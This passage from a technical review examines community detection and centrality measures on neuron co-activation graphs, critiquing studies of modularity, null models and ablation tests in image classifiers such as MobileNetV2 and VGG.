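Louvain can produce disconnected communities. If the only node connecting two parts of a community moves to another community, the two parts still count as one community although no edge joins them. *From Louvain to Leiden* (2018) treats this as the extreme case of a wider problem, poorly connected communities, and proposes the Leiden algorithm to solve it. After moving nodes between communities, Leiden may split each community into better-connected parts, which become the nodes of the next, smaller graph. It also moves nodes faster than Louvain because it skips those whose neighbourhoods haven't changed (*From Leiden to Pleasure Island*, 2025). Leiden seems the better default for co-activation graphs, since a community of neurons with no edges between its parts would be hard to interpret. However, when Leiden maximises modularity, it has all the weaknesses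 of that score.

Label propagation starts by giving each node its own label. Each node then repeatedly adopts the label with the largest total edge weight among its neighbours. In the example, $b$ has edges of weight 0.8 to $a$, 0.6 to $X$ and 0.4 to $c$, so it will adopt the label of $a$ and $X$ once they share one. The method is very fast and uses neither modularity nor a null model, but its results vary from run to run, and in a dense graph one label can spread to every node.

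Spectral clustering starts from a matrix that lists the actual edge weight minus the expected weight for every pair of nodes. The leading eigenvector of this matrix has one entry per node, and the sign of that entry determines which of two groups the node joins. The program can then split each group again. Blondel and colleagues put the practical limit of spectral methods at around 10,000 nodes, which is enough for Horta's graphs but not for a large language model.

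All of these methods put each node in exactly one community. This assumption is questionable for a neural network, where the same filter may respond to the wheels of both trucks and aeroplanes. Overlapping methods let a node belong to several communities, often to different degrees. For instance, if $b$ belonged to both triangles, its membership could be split in proportion to edge weight, with $1.4/1.8 = 0.78$ for its own triangle and 0.22 for the other. However, according to Blondel and colleagues, overlapping communities are harder to interpret and have more parameters to estimate.

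### Clothes, animals and vehicles

Horta and colleagues ran Louvain on graphs from three trained networks. Two were small convolutional networks, one for handwritten digits and one for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. The third was MobileNetV2, with an accuracy of 94.43% on CIFAR-10. Horta later added an untrained MobileNetV2 with random weights. The table shows which community Louvain put each of the ten classes in for each data set, at the default resolution.

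| Network | Classes in each community | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | T-shirt, pullover, coat, shirt / trouser, dress / sandal, sneaker, bag, ankle boot | above 0.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 0, 2, 4, 6 / 5, 7, 8, 9 / 1, 3 | above 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | deer, dog, horse / frog, bird, cat / airplane, ship, truck, automobile | 0.489 |
| CIFAR-10, untrained | airplane, cat, dog, ship / automobile, bird / deer, frog, horse, truck | 0.22 |

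The CIFAR-10 result is the most convincing because anybody could have predicted the division into animals and vehicles. If the ten classes were assigned at random to groups of three, three and four, the four vehicles would form the group of four only once in 210 times. The other groupings are easier to explain after the fact than to predict. A person would probably have put the cat with the dog rather than with the frog and the bird. The bag is the only item in its group that isn't a shoe, and in Horta and colleagues' drawing of the graph it lies close to the T-shirts and coats. They suggest that it sits at the intersection of two communities, which an overlapping method could represent. For the digits, Horta concedes that there is no clear meaning to check the groups against.

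The hidden neurons' contribution to these results is less clear. In a trained classifier, the "truck" and "automobile" outputs both tend to be higher on vehicles than on animals, so the two outputs are correlated. Clustering only the ten columns of class scores might therefore be enough to separate animals from vehicles. If so, the grouping could come from the outputs alone and would not show that the hidden neurons form an animal group and a vehicle group. Horta and colleagues think it plausible that filters for animal parts belong to the animal communities, but they leave the test to later work. A direct test would be to switch off a community and measure which classes the network classifies less accurately.

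When Horta and colleagues raised the resolution to 1.2, the two animal communities merged. They take this as evidence of a hierarchy in which the network first separates vehicles from animals, then divides the animals. On Fashion-MNIST, a higher resolution likewise merged trousers and dresses with the other clothes, leaving the shoes and bags apart. Under the usual convention, a higher resolution should produce more communities. The researchers drew their graphs in Gephi, and if they also ran Louvain there, their setting of 1.2 corresponds to $\gamma = 0.83$ and the merger would be expected.

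The modularity of the merged partition is harder to explain. Horta and colleagues report $Q = 0.489$ both for the three communities and for the two that remain after the merger, and the thesis repeats both numbers. Merging two communities leaves $Q$ unchanged only if the weight between them exactly equals the expected weight. Since two communities can't score above 0.5, a true value of 0.489 would also mean that at least 98.9% of the edge weight lies inside the animal or the vehicle community. For the two Fashion-MNIST communities, with $Q = 0.474$, the figure would be at least 97.4%. Such a clean separation would be a more striking finding than the grouping of the classes. It seems more likely that one number was copied by mistake, that the program included the resolution in the score, or that there were other communities containing only hidden neurons, which a list of classes would leave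 out. The merger doesn't depend on the reported score, but 0.489 is not a reliable figure for the modularity of a two-way split.

Horta also ran the method on the untrained network to check whether the communities depend on what a network has learned. All three of its communities mix animals and vehicles, and he concludes that the knowledge in the graph is only as good as the knowledge in the network. This control is weaker than it looks, because the output labels of an untrained network are arbitrary. Its "truck" neuron has no connection with trucks, so any sensible grouping of its outputs would be a coincidence, however well or badly the method works.

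A stricter control would keep the untrained network's hidden neurons but replace its outputs with the true labels. The "truck" node, for example, would be 1 for pictures of trucks and 0 for the rest. If animals and vehicles still separated, the images alone could produce the grouping. That result is quite possible, since ships and aeroplanes often appear against blue backgrounds and even random filters respond to colour. The threshold would need to be lower, because correlations with a single 0-or-1 label tend to be small. The drop in modularity from 0.489 to 0.22 is better evidence that training matters, but it comes from a single untrained network, and modularity scores from different graphs are hard to compare.

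### Modularity during training

Mostafa and Mondal asked whether modularity rises as a network learns. They built the co-firing graphs described in the previous section at 20 points during training, selecting 50 neurons per class. Each graph covers one layer and contains no output classes. They report similar results with 25 and 100 neurons per class.

Mostafa and Mondal's networks have only fully connected layers and were trained with dropout, which temporarily switches off random neurons. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks each have two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The CIFAR-10 network has six hidden layers, and the network for Plant Village, a collection of leaf photographs, has seven. As a control, they trained two more networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with randomised labels, which left nothing useful to learn.

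Over training, the groups of neurons for different classes became more distinct. In the first layer of the MNIST network, the number of selected neurons belonging to only one class rose from 110 to 156. The digits 4 and 9 shared the most neurons exclusively with each other, 28 at the first checkpoint and 24 at the last.

Mostafa and Mondal then correlated modularity with training accuracy across the 20 checkpoints. They used both standard modularity and a version that accounts for edge weights and lets a neuron belong to several classes. The table gives the Pearson correlations for each layer, from the first hidden layer to the last.

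| Data set | Final training accuracy | Standard modularity | Weighted, overlapping modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.56% | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.36, 0.77 |
| MNIST, random labels | 12.44% | −0.44, 0.46 | −0.63, 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.80% | 0.42, 0.62 | 0.56, 0.78 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random labels | 11.02% | 0.28, 0.14 | 0.43, 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.24% | −0.05, 0.62, 0.29, 0.06, 0.01, −0.49 | 0.42, 0.78, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.02 |
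| Plant Village | 80.65% | 0.24, 0.05, 0.40, −0.15, 0.04, 0.03, 0.46 | 0.24, 0.59, 0.84, 0.88, 0.71, 0.66, 0.62 |

The relation depends heavily on the measure. With overlapping communities, most layers after the first show correlations between 0.6 and 0.9. With standard modularity, which Louvain maximises, most correlations are weak and some are negative. Mostafa and Mondal also state that the correlation is stronger in later layers for all data sets, but in the CIFAR-10 network it falls to 0.02 in the last hidden layer.

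Even the high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Accuracy mostly rises during training, so anything else that rises during training will correlate with it, even if the two are unrelated. With 20 independent observations, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.44 to pass the usual test of significance, and successive checkpoints of the same network are far from independent. The second layer of the MNIST network with random labels reaches a correlation of 0.48, although that network learned almost nothing. Comparing many networks that had trained for the same time but reached different accuracies would be a fairer test. The study shows that neurons become more specific to classes while a network learns, but it does not show that modularity can be used to tell a good network from a bad one.

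### Random graphs, missed groups and rival partitions

A graph with no communities still gets a positive modularity, because random edges fall unevenly and an algorithm that tries thousands of partitions will find one that fits the unevenness. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, explain that the null model uses only average values and does not account for these fluctuations. The problem is worse in sparse graphs, since a standard approximation for the maximum modularity of a large random graph is about $0.97/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the average number of edges per node.

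For the CIFAR-10 graph, with about 92 edges per node, this gives 0.10, so the 0.489 is well above what random edges would produce. The untrained network's 0.22 is harder to judge because a random graph with 20 edges per node would score about the same, and Horta doesn't give the density of the untrained graph. Good and colleagues advise against comparing modularity across networks because the best score depends on the size of the network and the number of groups.

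The remedy is to run Louvain on many randomised copies of each graph and measure how far the real score exceeds theirs. The copies should keep the number of edges and, as nearly as possible, the strength of every node. Shuffling each neuron's activations across all the images would be a weak test, because with 10,000 images hardly any correlation would exceed the threshold of 0.3, and almost any real graph would pass. Shuffling only among images of the same class would be more informative. It would preserve each neuron's class preferences but destroy every other relation between neurons, so it could show whether the communities reflect more than shared class preferences.

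Modularity can also miss small communities, a problem known as the resolution limit. Good and colleagues show that merging two communities raises $Q$ whenever the weight between them exceeds the expected $s_is_j/2m$, however densely each is connected internally. Their example is a ring of 24 groups of five fully connected nodes, with a single edge between neighbouring groups. The 24 groups are the obvious communities and give $Q = 0.8674$, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs gives 0.8712, so an algorithm that maximises modularity will prefer the 12 pairs.

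The effect would be noticeable in the CIFAR-10 graph. If all edges count equally, two groups of 50 neurons with an average number of edges would share about $4{,}600^2/368{,}288 \approx 57$ of the 2,500 possible edges between them under the null model. If they shared 58, merging them would raise $Q$, even if every pair of neurons within each group were connected. The vehicle community could therefore contain a separate group of neurons for cars and trucks, so finding three communities is no evidence that the network has only three.

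To look for smaller groups, a researcher can raise the resolution $\gamma$, run the algorithm again inside each community, or inspect the early passes of Louvain. Good and colleagues object that one usually can't know which $\gamma$ is right without already knowing the groups. The classes in a co-activation graph could guide the choice, but a researcher who picks the resolution at which the classes form sensible groups can no longer present those groups as a finding. Reporting the communities over a range of resolutions avoids this problem.

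The resolution limit does not affect all weighted graphs. In another example from Good and colleagues, the weight that linked each group to its two neighbours is instead spread thinly over links to all the other groups, and merging groups then never increases modularity. An unthresholded correlation graph is closer to this case because it has weak edges nearly everywhere. Dropping every edge below 0.3 may therefore make the resolution limit worse.

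Very different partitions can also have almost the same modularity. In a network of 20 equal groups, merging two of them lowers modularity by at most 0.005. There are at least $2^{19}$, or about 500,000, ways to make such mergers, which makes the best partition hard to identify. Good and colleagues found the same problem in the metabolic network of the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*, which has 482 nodes. High-scoring partitions of that network differed even in which nodes belonged to the largest groups.

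Horta and colleagues ran Louvain ten times on the CIFAR-10 graph and got the same community structure every time. This suggests that the search is stable, provided that the program visited the nodes in a different order in each run. But all ten runs used the same graph, so they don't show whether the communities would survive a different sample of images, a threshold of 0.35 or a second MobileNetV2 trained from other starting weights. The printed result also covers only the ten classes, out of 4,012 nodes. Good and colleagues suggest combining many good partitions rather than relying on one. For a co-activation graph, one could record how often each pair of nodes lands in the same community over many samples of images and many trained networks. Across networks, this would work only for the classes, because hidden neurons in one network have no counterparts in another.

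### A null model for correlations

The objections so far apply to any graph, but MacMahon and Garlaschelli raise one that is specific to correlations. The null model distributes edge weights as if they were independent, but strong correlations are transitive, so they constrain one another. The real graph is therefore compared with graphs that no set of activations could produce. *Mesoscopic Structure of the Stock Market and Portfolio Optimization* (2021) repeats the objection for share prices.

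MacMahon and Garlaschelli work out what the null model means for a full correlation matrix. The expected weight $s_is_j/2m$ equals the product of the two neurons' correlations with the total activation, where the total for each image is the sum of all neurons' standardised activations. Standard modularity therefore rewards pairs that correlate more than their common relation to the total would predict. If the neurons were independent, the expected correlation would be zero.

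The difference matters most when communities vary in size. MacMahon and Garlaschelli take 1,000 variables in eight groups, with perfect correlation inside each group and none between them. If the groups are equally large, the null model's expected correlation is 0.125 for every pair, so no group is favoured. If their sizes range from 4 to 502, the expected correlation is 0.75 inside the largest group and 0.37 between the two largest. Each pair inside the largest group then adds only about 0.25 to the score before normalisation, while a pair in the smallest adds nearly 1. The largest community becomes the hardest to detect, and changing $\gamma$ doesn't remove the bias.

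This calculation applies only roughly to Horta's graphs, because the threshold has removed most of the entries from the correlation matrices. The strength of the bias would depend on how many hidden neurons each community contains, which a list of the classes doesn't show. A single threshold for the whole system also hides any group whose internal correlations are moderate but still clearly stronger than its correlations with the rest, as MacMahon and Garlaschelli point out. For example, a group of neurons that correlate at 0.25 with one another and at zero with everything else would not appear in Horta's graph.

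Their solution is to drop the threshold and divide the correlation matrix into three parts, using its eigenvalues. For $N$ unrelated variables and $T$ samples, random matrix theory predicts that nearly all eigenvalues lie below

$$\lambda_+ = \left(1 + \sqrt{N/T}\right)^2$$

Eigenvalues below this limit count as noise. The largest eigenvalue often represents a movement common to the whole system. In ten years of daily data for 445 American stocks, the largest eigenvalue was about 175, far above the limit of about 2, because most stocks rise and fall with the market. The eigenvalues in between represent groups, and the method uses only these to search for communities. Neurons might have a common movement too, for example if high-contrast images raise most activations at once.

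For 4,012 neurons and 10,000 images, the limit would be 2.67. Like the full version of partial correlation, the method needs more images than neurons. It suits neural networks better than stock markets in one respect, because a trained network stays the same however many images it processes, while a longer series of share prices includes years when the market behaved differently. The method also keeps the negative correlations that Horta discards. After the subtraction, the communities it finds are positively correlated internally and negatively correlated with one another, as one would expect of groups of neurons for animals and vehicles.

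The choice of replacement is also open to dispute. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) tested several null models on five sets of real correlations. With MacMahon and Garlaschelli's version, which removes both the noise and the common movement, the communities were not statistically significant in any of them. With another null model, there were significant communities even in a matrix designed as a baseline without any. Since the choice of null model can determine whether any communities are found, a useful check on the CIFAR-10 result would be to repeat it with two or three null models and see whether the vehicles are still grouped together.

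## Whether communities are working parts of the network

A community is a component of the network, for instance the part that recognises vehicles, only if its neurons affect what the network outputs. A correlation between neurons doesn't show that they have any effect on the output.

### Correlated neurons with different effects

Suppose two filters respond to wheels and have identical activations on every image, but later layers give the first a large weight and the second a weight of zero. Their correlation is 1, so a community detection algorithm will almost certainly put them in the same community, but switching off the second doesn't change the network's output. Training doesn't necessarily remove such a filter, because a neuron that later layers ignore causes no errors.

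Neurons can also work together without correlating. Suppose a network adds two unrelated digits, one in each half of an image. The neurons that identify the left digit will hardly correlate with those that identify the right one, yet the sum depends on both. A co-activation graph could reveal these two groups, but it would not show that the network combines their results.

Duplicate filters are another complication. If two filters carry the same information and later layers use both, switching off one may do little harm, but switching off both removes the information. A group can therefore be important even if none of its members is important alone, so researchers need to switch off the whole group to test its importance.

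### What a removal test has to show

If the vehicle community in the CIFAR-10 graph handles vehicles, removing its hidden neurons should harm vehicle recognition more than animal recognition. The difference should also be larger than when random groups with the same number of neurons from each layer are removed. Without that comparison the result means little, because removing several hundred neurons would damage almost any network, and the damage depends on which layers they come from.

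Suppose that removing the community lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points on vehicles and by 4 on animals, a difference of 21 points. If removing each of 19 random groups gives differences between −5 and 6 points, the community ranks first of 20, which would happen by chance one time in 20.

Harm from removing a community is evidence that it is a working part only if the harm is specific, because removing correlated neurons can do more damage than removing random ones even when the group has no function of its own. Suppose 50 neurons feed a later neuron, each with a weight of 1 and an activation whose standard deviation is 1. If they are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of about 7. If each pair correlates at 0.3, it is about 28, because the neurons rise and fall together. Removing the correlated group therefore disturbs the later neuron about four times as much. Random neurons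 in a real layer also correlate somewhat, so the actual difference would be smaller.

Even a specific effect would not show that the community matters as a group. Its neurons probably correlate with the vehicle outputs, and removing any set of such neurons might harm vehicle classification. A stricter control would remove equally correlated neurons from other communities.

The result also depends on how neurons are removed. Setting a neuron's activation to zero is simple, but if the neuron is normally active, later layers receive an unusual input, which may itself cause errors. Replacing the activation with its average over the data removes the information about the current image but keeps the activation at its usual level.

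### Switching on the neurons most correlated with a class

Horta also ran the opposite test, switching neurons on. For each class, he artificially activated the hidden neurons with the strongest edges to the class node, choosing them from the first fully connected layer after the convolutional layers. He tried several group sizes. With seven neurons per class, the network predicted the expected class for all ten Fashion-MNIST classes and for 80% of the handwritten digits.

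He reports no comparison with random sets of neurons, but luck is an implausible explanation. If seven random neurons produced each class equally often, the chance of ten correct predictions out of ten would be one in ten billion. The test shows that neurons with strong edges to a class can push the network towards that class, which correlation alone would not guarantee. A more useful comparison would be with a simpler way of choosing neurons, such as taking those with the highest average activation on images of the class, because it would show whether the graph adds anything.

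The Fashion-MNIST result may also be less impressive than the result for digits. Horta describes the tested layer as not directly connected to the output, but the Fashion-MNIST network has only two fully connected layers. If one of them is the output layer, the seven neurons feed the class scores directly. Neurons that correlate strongly with a class would then often have a large positive weight to it, and the test would be easy to pass.

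The larger problem is that the activations are artificial. Horta remarks that the absence of other neurons can influence the prediction, which suggests that the rest of the layer was off. Real images probably never produce that state. The test therefore shows that the neurons are sufficient to produce a class under unusual conditions, but not that the network relies on them when it classifies an image of a sandal. The test also covers only the neighbours of one class node, not a community. For later work, Horta proposes a more direct test, in which removing the most central neurons from the community that contains the shoes should harm predictions of "sandal" more than those of "coat".

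### Groups found from the weights

Other researchers look for groups in the learned weights. Since the weights are the network's own connections, one might expect these groups to be closer to working parts.

*Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018) puts neurons in the same community if they have similar connections to the layers before and after them. For each neuron, the method records which connections are strongly positive and which are strongly negative. It then fits a statistical model in which every community has its own probability of a positive or negative connection to each neuron in the neighbouring layers. Members of a community don't need to be connected to each other, so these communities are a different kind of group from those Louvain finds.

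To find out what a community does, Watanabe and colleagues replace the activations of all its neurons with their averages and measure how much each output changes:

$$v_{cj} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_{ij} - z_{ij}\right)^2}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is output $j$ for input $i$ in the intact network, and $z_{ij}$ is the same output after the replacement. They measure each input's effect on the community similarly, by replacing that input with its average.

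The first experiment has a known answer, because one large network was trained on data generated by three separate small networks. The method found three communities in each layer, each related only to the inputs and outputs of one of the small networks. This is good evidence that the method can find independent parts where they exist.

The parts were less distinct in a network that classified simple drawings into ten shapes. One community contributed mainly to the outputs for rectangles, crosses, ribbons and pairs of lines, and several communities in the same layer used similar information or affected similar outputs. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that this made the communities' roles hard to interpret. They don't compare the communities with random groups. This matters because $v_{cj}$ isn't adjusted for size, so a large community will usually seem more influential than a small one.

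Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, ask whether trained weights form groups at all. They connect neurons in adjacent layers by edges whose weight is the absolute value of the learned weight, or, between convolutional filters, the sum of the absolute values. Spectral clustering then divides the graph into 12 clusters, which they score with the normalised cut:

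$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the weight of the edges that leave cluster $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of its nodes. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's weight that leads outside it. In the six-node example, where the two triangles are the clusters, this average is 9%.

As a baseline, Filan and colleagues shuffle the weights within each layer and cluster the result, usually 50 times per network. The table shows some of their results, converted to the share of weight that leaves a cluster, so lower values mean clearer clusters. "Pruned" networks had 90% of their weights removed towards the end of training.

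| Network | Trained | Shuffled | Clearer than every shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 84% | 85% | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, dropout, pruned | 70% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, L1 penalty, pruned | 84% | 23% | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 89% | 89% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout and L2 penalty | 70% | 69% | 1 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout and L2 penalty, pruned | 51% | 67% | 4 of 5 |
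| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65% | 68% | 1 of 1 |

VGG is a family of convolutional networks, and ImageNet is a large photograph dataset with a thousand classes. L1 and L2 penalties discourage large weights during training. The clusters are often more distinct than expected by chance, but they are far from separate. Even in the pruned VGG networks, about half of a cluster's connection weight goes to neurons outside it. The result also depends heavily on how the network was trained, and only one of the five unpruned VGG networks for CIFAR-10 was more clearly clustered than all of its shuffled versions.

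Two further experiments give evidence on whether the clusters have a function. In the first, Filan and colleagues gave networks two digits side by side. When the digits were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, all five unpruned networks had clearer clusters than their shuffled versions. When the two digits were the same and the network had to name that digit, only two of five did. This fits the idea that clusters form when a task has separate parts.

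In the second, they trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. Networks that couldn't learn the labels were no more clustered than their shuffles. When the data set was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout had clearer clusters than every shuffle, to about the same degree as networks trained on real digits. Clustering therefore seems to come from learning rather than the training procedure alone. But memorising noise has no obvious sub-tasks, so clusters in the weights do not have to correspond to abilities a person could name.

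### Removing groups of both kinds

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) make the most direct comparison in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They group each network's neurons once by weights and once by correlations, then remove the groups and measure the damage. The correlation graph uses Spearman correlations between activations before the ReLU. They square the correlations, which removes the sign, and apply no threshold.

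Spectral clustering divides each smaller network into 16 clusters and each ImageNet network into 32. Hod and colleagues then split the clusters by layer and compare each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They remove a group by setting all weights into and out of its neurons to zero. They then measure the drop in overall accuracy and the difference between the largest and smallest drops for individual classes. Removing a group that handles only certain classes should produce a large difference.

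They summarise the results in two ways. The Fisher statistic shows whether unusually many groups rank near the top compared with their random counterparts. If $p_i$ is the rank of group $i$ as a fraction, with values near 0 for the most damaging groups, the statistic is

$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

The effect measure averages $2x/(x+\mu)$ over all groups, where $x$ is the damage from the real group and $\mu$ is the average damage from its random counterparts. A value above 1 means that real groups typically do more damage. If the groups are no different from random ones, the expected value is 0.98.

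The two measures can disagree because the logarithm gives extra weight to the highest ranks. If half of the groups did more damage than all 19 random ones and the other half did less than all of them, the Fisher statistic would be 1.86, even though the average rank would be exactly in the middle. The table gives the results when Hod and colleagues clustered each network as a whole. ResNet18 is another convolutional network.

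| Network | Groups from | Accuracy drop: Fisher | Accuracy drop: effect | Class range: Fisher | Class range: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | weights | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| | correlations | 1.46 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | weights | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| | correlations | 1.73 | 1.08 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | weights | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
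| | correlations | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | weights | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| | correlations | 1.89 | 1.13 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | weights | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 |
| | correlations | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Hod and colleagues also clustered each layer separately with its neighbours, which makes 20 combinations of network and method. In 19 of them, significantly more groups than expected were important for overall accuracy. But the typical group was clearly more important than a random one in only five combinations, four of them from VGG-16. Clustering either kind of graph therefore finds some groups that matter, mixed with many that matter no more than random ones.

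Neither kind of graph does consistently better. Weights do better in six of the ten direct comparisons by the Fisher statistic for accuracy, and correlations do better in four. This is somewhat surprising, since the weights describe the computation itself and the correlations describe only its results. Hod and colleagues compare how much damage the groups do, not which neurons are in them, so the two methods may still find different neurons.

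The class-range results give less support to the idea that communities belong to particular classes. Only two of the 20 combinations are significant, both for groups derived from the weights of the CIFAR-10 networks. None of the ten groupings derived from correlations is significant, and the effect measure is below 1 in all of them, which means that removing a typical correlated group spreads the damage more evenly over the classes than removing random neurons does.

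This is evidence against interpreting the CIFAR-10 communities in Horta's graph as one part for animals and another for vehicles, but it isn't conclusive. His graph includes the output classes and drops negative correlations, and Louvain found three communities rather than 16. Hod and colleagues got similar results for CIFAR-10 with eight clusters, but did not try fewer. Their range also depends on only two classes, the most and the least affected. Comparing the average drops for vehicles and animals would be less noisy and test the claim more directly.

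Groups may also specialise in features that many classes share, such as edges or textures. To test this, Hod and colleagues generated an image for each group that activates its neurons as strongly as possible. If one image can activate the whole group, its neurons probably respond to related things. In the CIFAR-10 networks, groups from correlations did far better than groups from weights, with Fisher statistics of 2.34 and 2.67 against 1.46 and 1.00. But the method nearly guarantees this, because neurons that vary together on real images should be easy to activate together with an artificial one. On ImageNet, the two kinds scored about the same, even though groups from weights had no such built-in advantage.

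Another experiment used the task of adding two digits shown side by side in an image. Nearly all clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, and more clearly so than random groups, whether the clusters came from weights or from correlations. Correlations can therefore identify neurons that share a sub-task, at least when the inputs to the sub-tasks are independent, which parts of real photographs rarely are.

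Duplicates could explain some of these results. Near-copies of a neuron have similar weights and similar activations, so both methods would group them, and removing them all would do more harm than removing one. Hod and colleagues reply that correlations should be especially good at finding duplicates, but the groups found from correlations were not reliably more important. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should contain fewer duplicates, and report equally strong or stronger results for many of the measures. This second argument is hard to assess because the results for these networks are identical in the tables for removal and for generated images, so at least one set of numbers is probably a copying mistake.

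### Similar inputs and similar effects

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compare the members of the groups directly. They distinguish upstream similarity, where two neurons respond alike to inputs, from downstream similarity, where they affect the output alike. Correlation measures upstream similarity.

The difference is easy to see in the last hidden layer. Suppose two neurons respond to wheels, but one has a weight of 1 to "truck" and 0 to "automobile", and the other has the reverse. They are similar upstream but affect different outputs downstream. A third neuron that responds to cargo containers and has a weight of 1 to "truck" is similar to the first downstream, even if the two rarely fire together.

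Lange and colleagues use four basic measures. The upstream ones are the covariance of two neurons' activations and the similarity of their responses to small changes in the pixels. The downstream ones are the similarity of their effects on the output scores and how much one neuron's effect on the error depends on the other. Each also has a version adjusted for how strongly single neurons vary or respond, which makes eight in total. The adjusted covariance is the absolute value of the Pearson correlation, so it is the closest of the eight to an edge in a co-activation graph.

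They trained 270 small fully connected networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. For every measure, they divided each hidden layer into the groups with the highest modularity they could find. Groups from different upstream measures usually agreed well, as did groups from different downstream measures, but upstream and downstream groups agreed little with each other. A comparison with 500 untrained networks showed that training had reduced this gap only slightly.

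Where a network has this gap, a community of correlated neurons mostly shows which neurons receive similar information, and is only weak evidence of which ones the network uses for the same purpose. This could also explain why the groups based on correlations in Hod's experiments were not specific to classes. It would not explain why the groups based on weights did little better, since those reflect a neuron's outgoing connections as well as its incoming ones.

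Lange and colleagues also found that dropout greatly raised modularity, although they had expected it to spread functions over more neurons and lower modularity. The number of groups hardly changed, but the neurons within each group became near-copies of one another, perhaps because this let one neuron replace another that dropout had switched off. High modularity in networks trained with dropout, such as those of Mostafa and Mondal, may therefore reflect duplicate neurons more than a division of labour.

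These networks are very small, and MNIST may not have separate sub-tasks for groups of neurons to specialise in. A co-activation graph also contains the output classes, which could cause neurons with similar effects to be placed in the same community. A researcher could check this by grouping the neurons in each layer of MobileNetV2 twice, once by correlation and once by their effect on the output scores. If most of the vehicle community stayed together in the second grouping, removing it would be a much more promising experiment.

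## Centrality and the importance of single neurons

Community detection groups neurons but doesn't rank them within a group, so it can't show which ones the network depends on most. Centrality scores rank every neuron by its position in the graph. If removing the highest-scoring neurons did the most damage, researchers could find important neurons without switching off thousands of them one at a time. Horta and colleagues tested two such scores, strength and PageRank, and got results that are hard to reconcile.

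### Strength, PageRank and betweenness

A node's strength, which also appears in the modularity formula, is

$$s_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, or zero if they have no edge. In the six-node example, $c$ has the highest strength, $0.8 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.9$, and $b$ comes next with $0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.8$. Both owe their lead to the bridge edge of 0.4 between the two triangles. Without it, $c$ would tie with $a$ at 1.5, and $b$ would tie with $d$ at 1.4.

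A neuron with high strength varies together with many others. It may be important because many neurons depend on it, or unimportant because many neurons carry the same information. For example, a neuron with 20 near-copies, each correlated with it at 0.9, gets a strength of 18 from the copies alone, although removing it would hardly change the network's output. The only neuron that responds to a rare but decisive detail may have a strength close to zero.

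PageRank was Google's method for ranking web pages. Perra and Fortunato (2008), in *Spectral centrality measures in complex networks*, describe it as a model of a person who mostly follows links and sometimes jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time this person spends there. Horta and colleagues use a version for weighted graphs:

$$PR_i = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_j A_{ij}\frac{PR_j}{s_j}$$

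$N$ is the number of nodes, and the damping factor $d$ is the probability of following an edge rather than jumping to a random node. Each node divides its score among its neighbours, so a neuron has a high PageRank if it correlates with many others, especially ones with high scores or few other edges.

Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. Davis and colleagues give the formula

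$$B(v) = \sum_{s \neq t \neq v}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

where $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. In the example, every path between the triangles uses the bridge. Node $b$ lies on the paths from $a$ and $X$ to each of the three nodes on the other side, so its betweenness is 6 if each pair counts once. The same is true of $c$, and the other nodes score zero.

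| Node | Strength | Share of total strength | PageRank, $d = 0.85$ | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 1.9 | 0.207 | 0.202 | 6 |
| $b$ | 1.8 | 0.196 | 0.192 | 6 |
| $a$ | 1.5 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0 |
| $d$ | 1.4 | 0.152 | 0.154 | 0 |
| $X$ | 1.3 | 0.141 | 0.144 | 0 |
| $Y$ | 1.3 | 0.141 | 0.144 | 0 |

A neuron with high betweenness connects groups that otherwise have little in common, as a filter for blue backgrounds might connect ships with birds. But paths in a co-activation graph follow correlations, not the flow of signals through the network. The shortest path from $X$ to $Y$ runs through $b$ and $c$, even though the network never passes signals from an output class back to a hidden neuron. Weighted betweenness also requires converting correlations into distances, such as $1/A_{ij}$. If the correlations themselves are used as distances, the shortest paths tend to run through the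 weakest edges.

### Removing neurons in order of centrality

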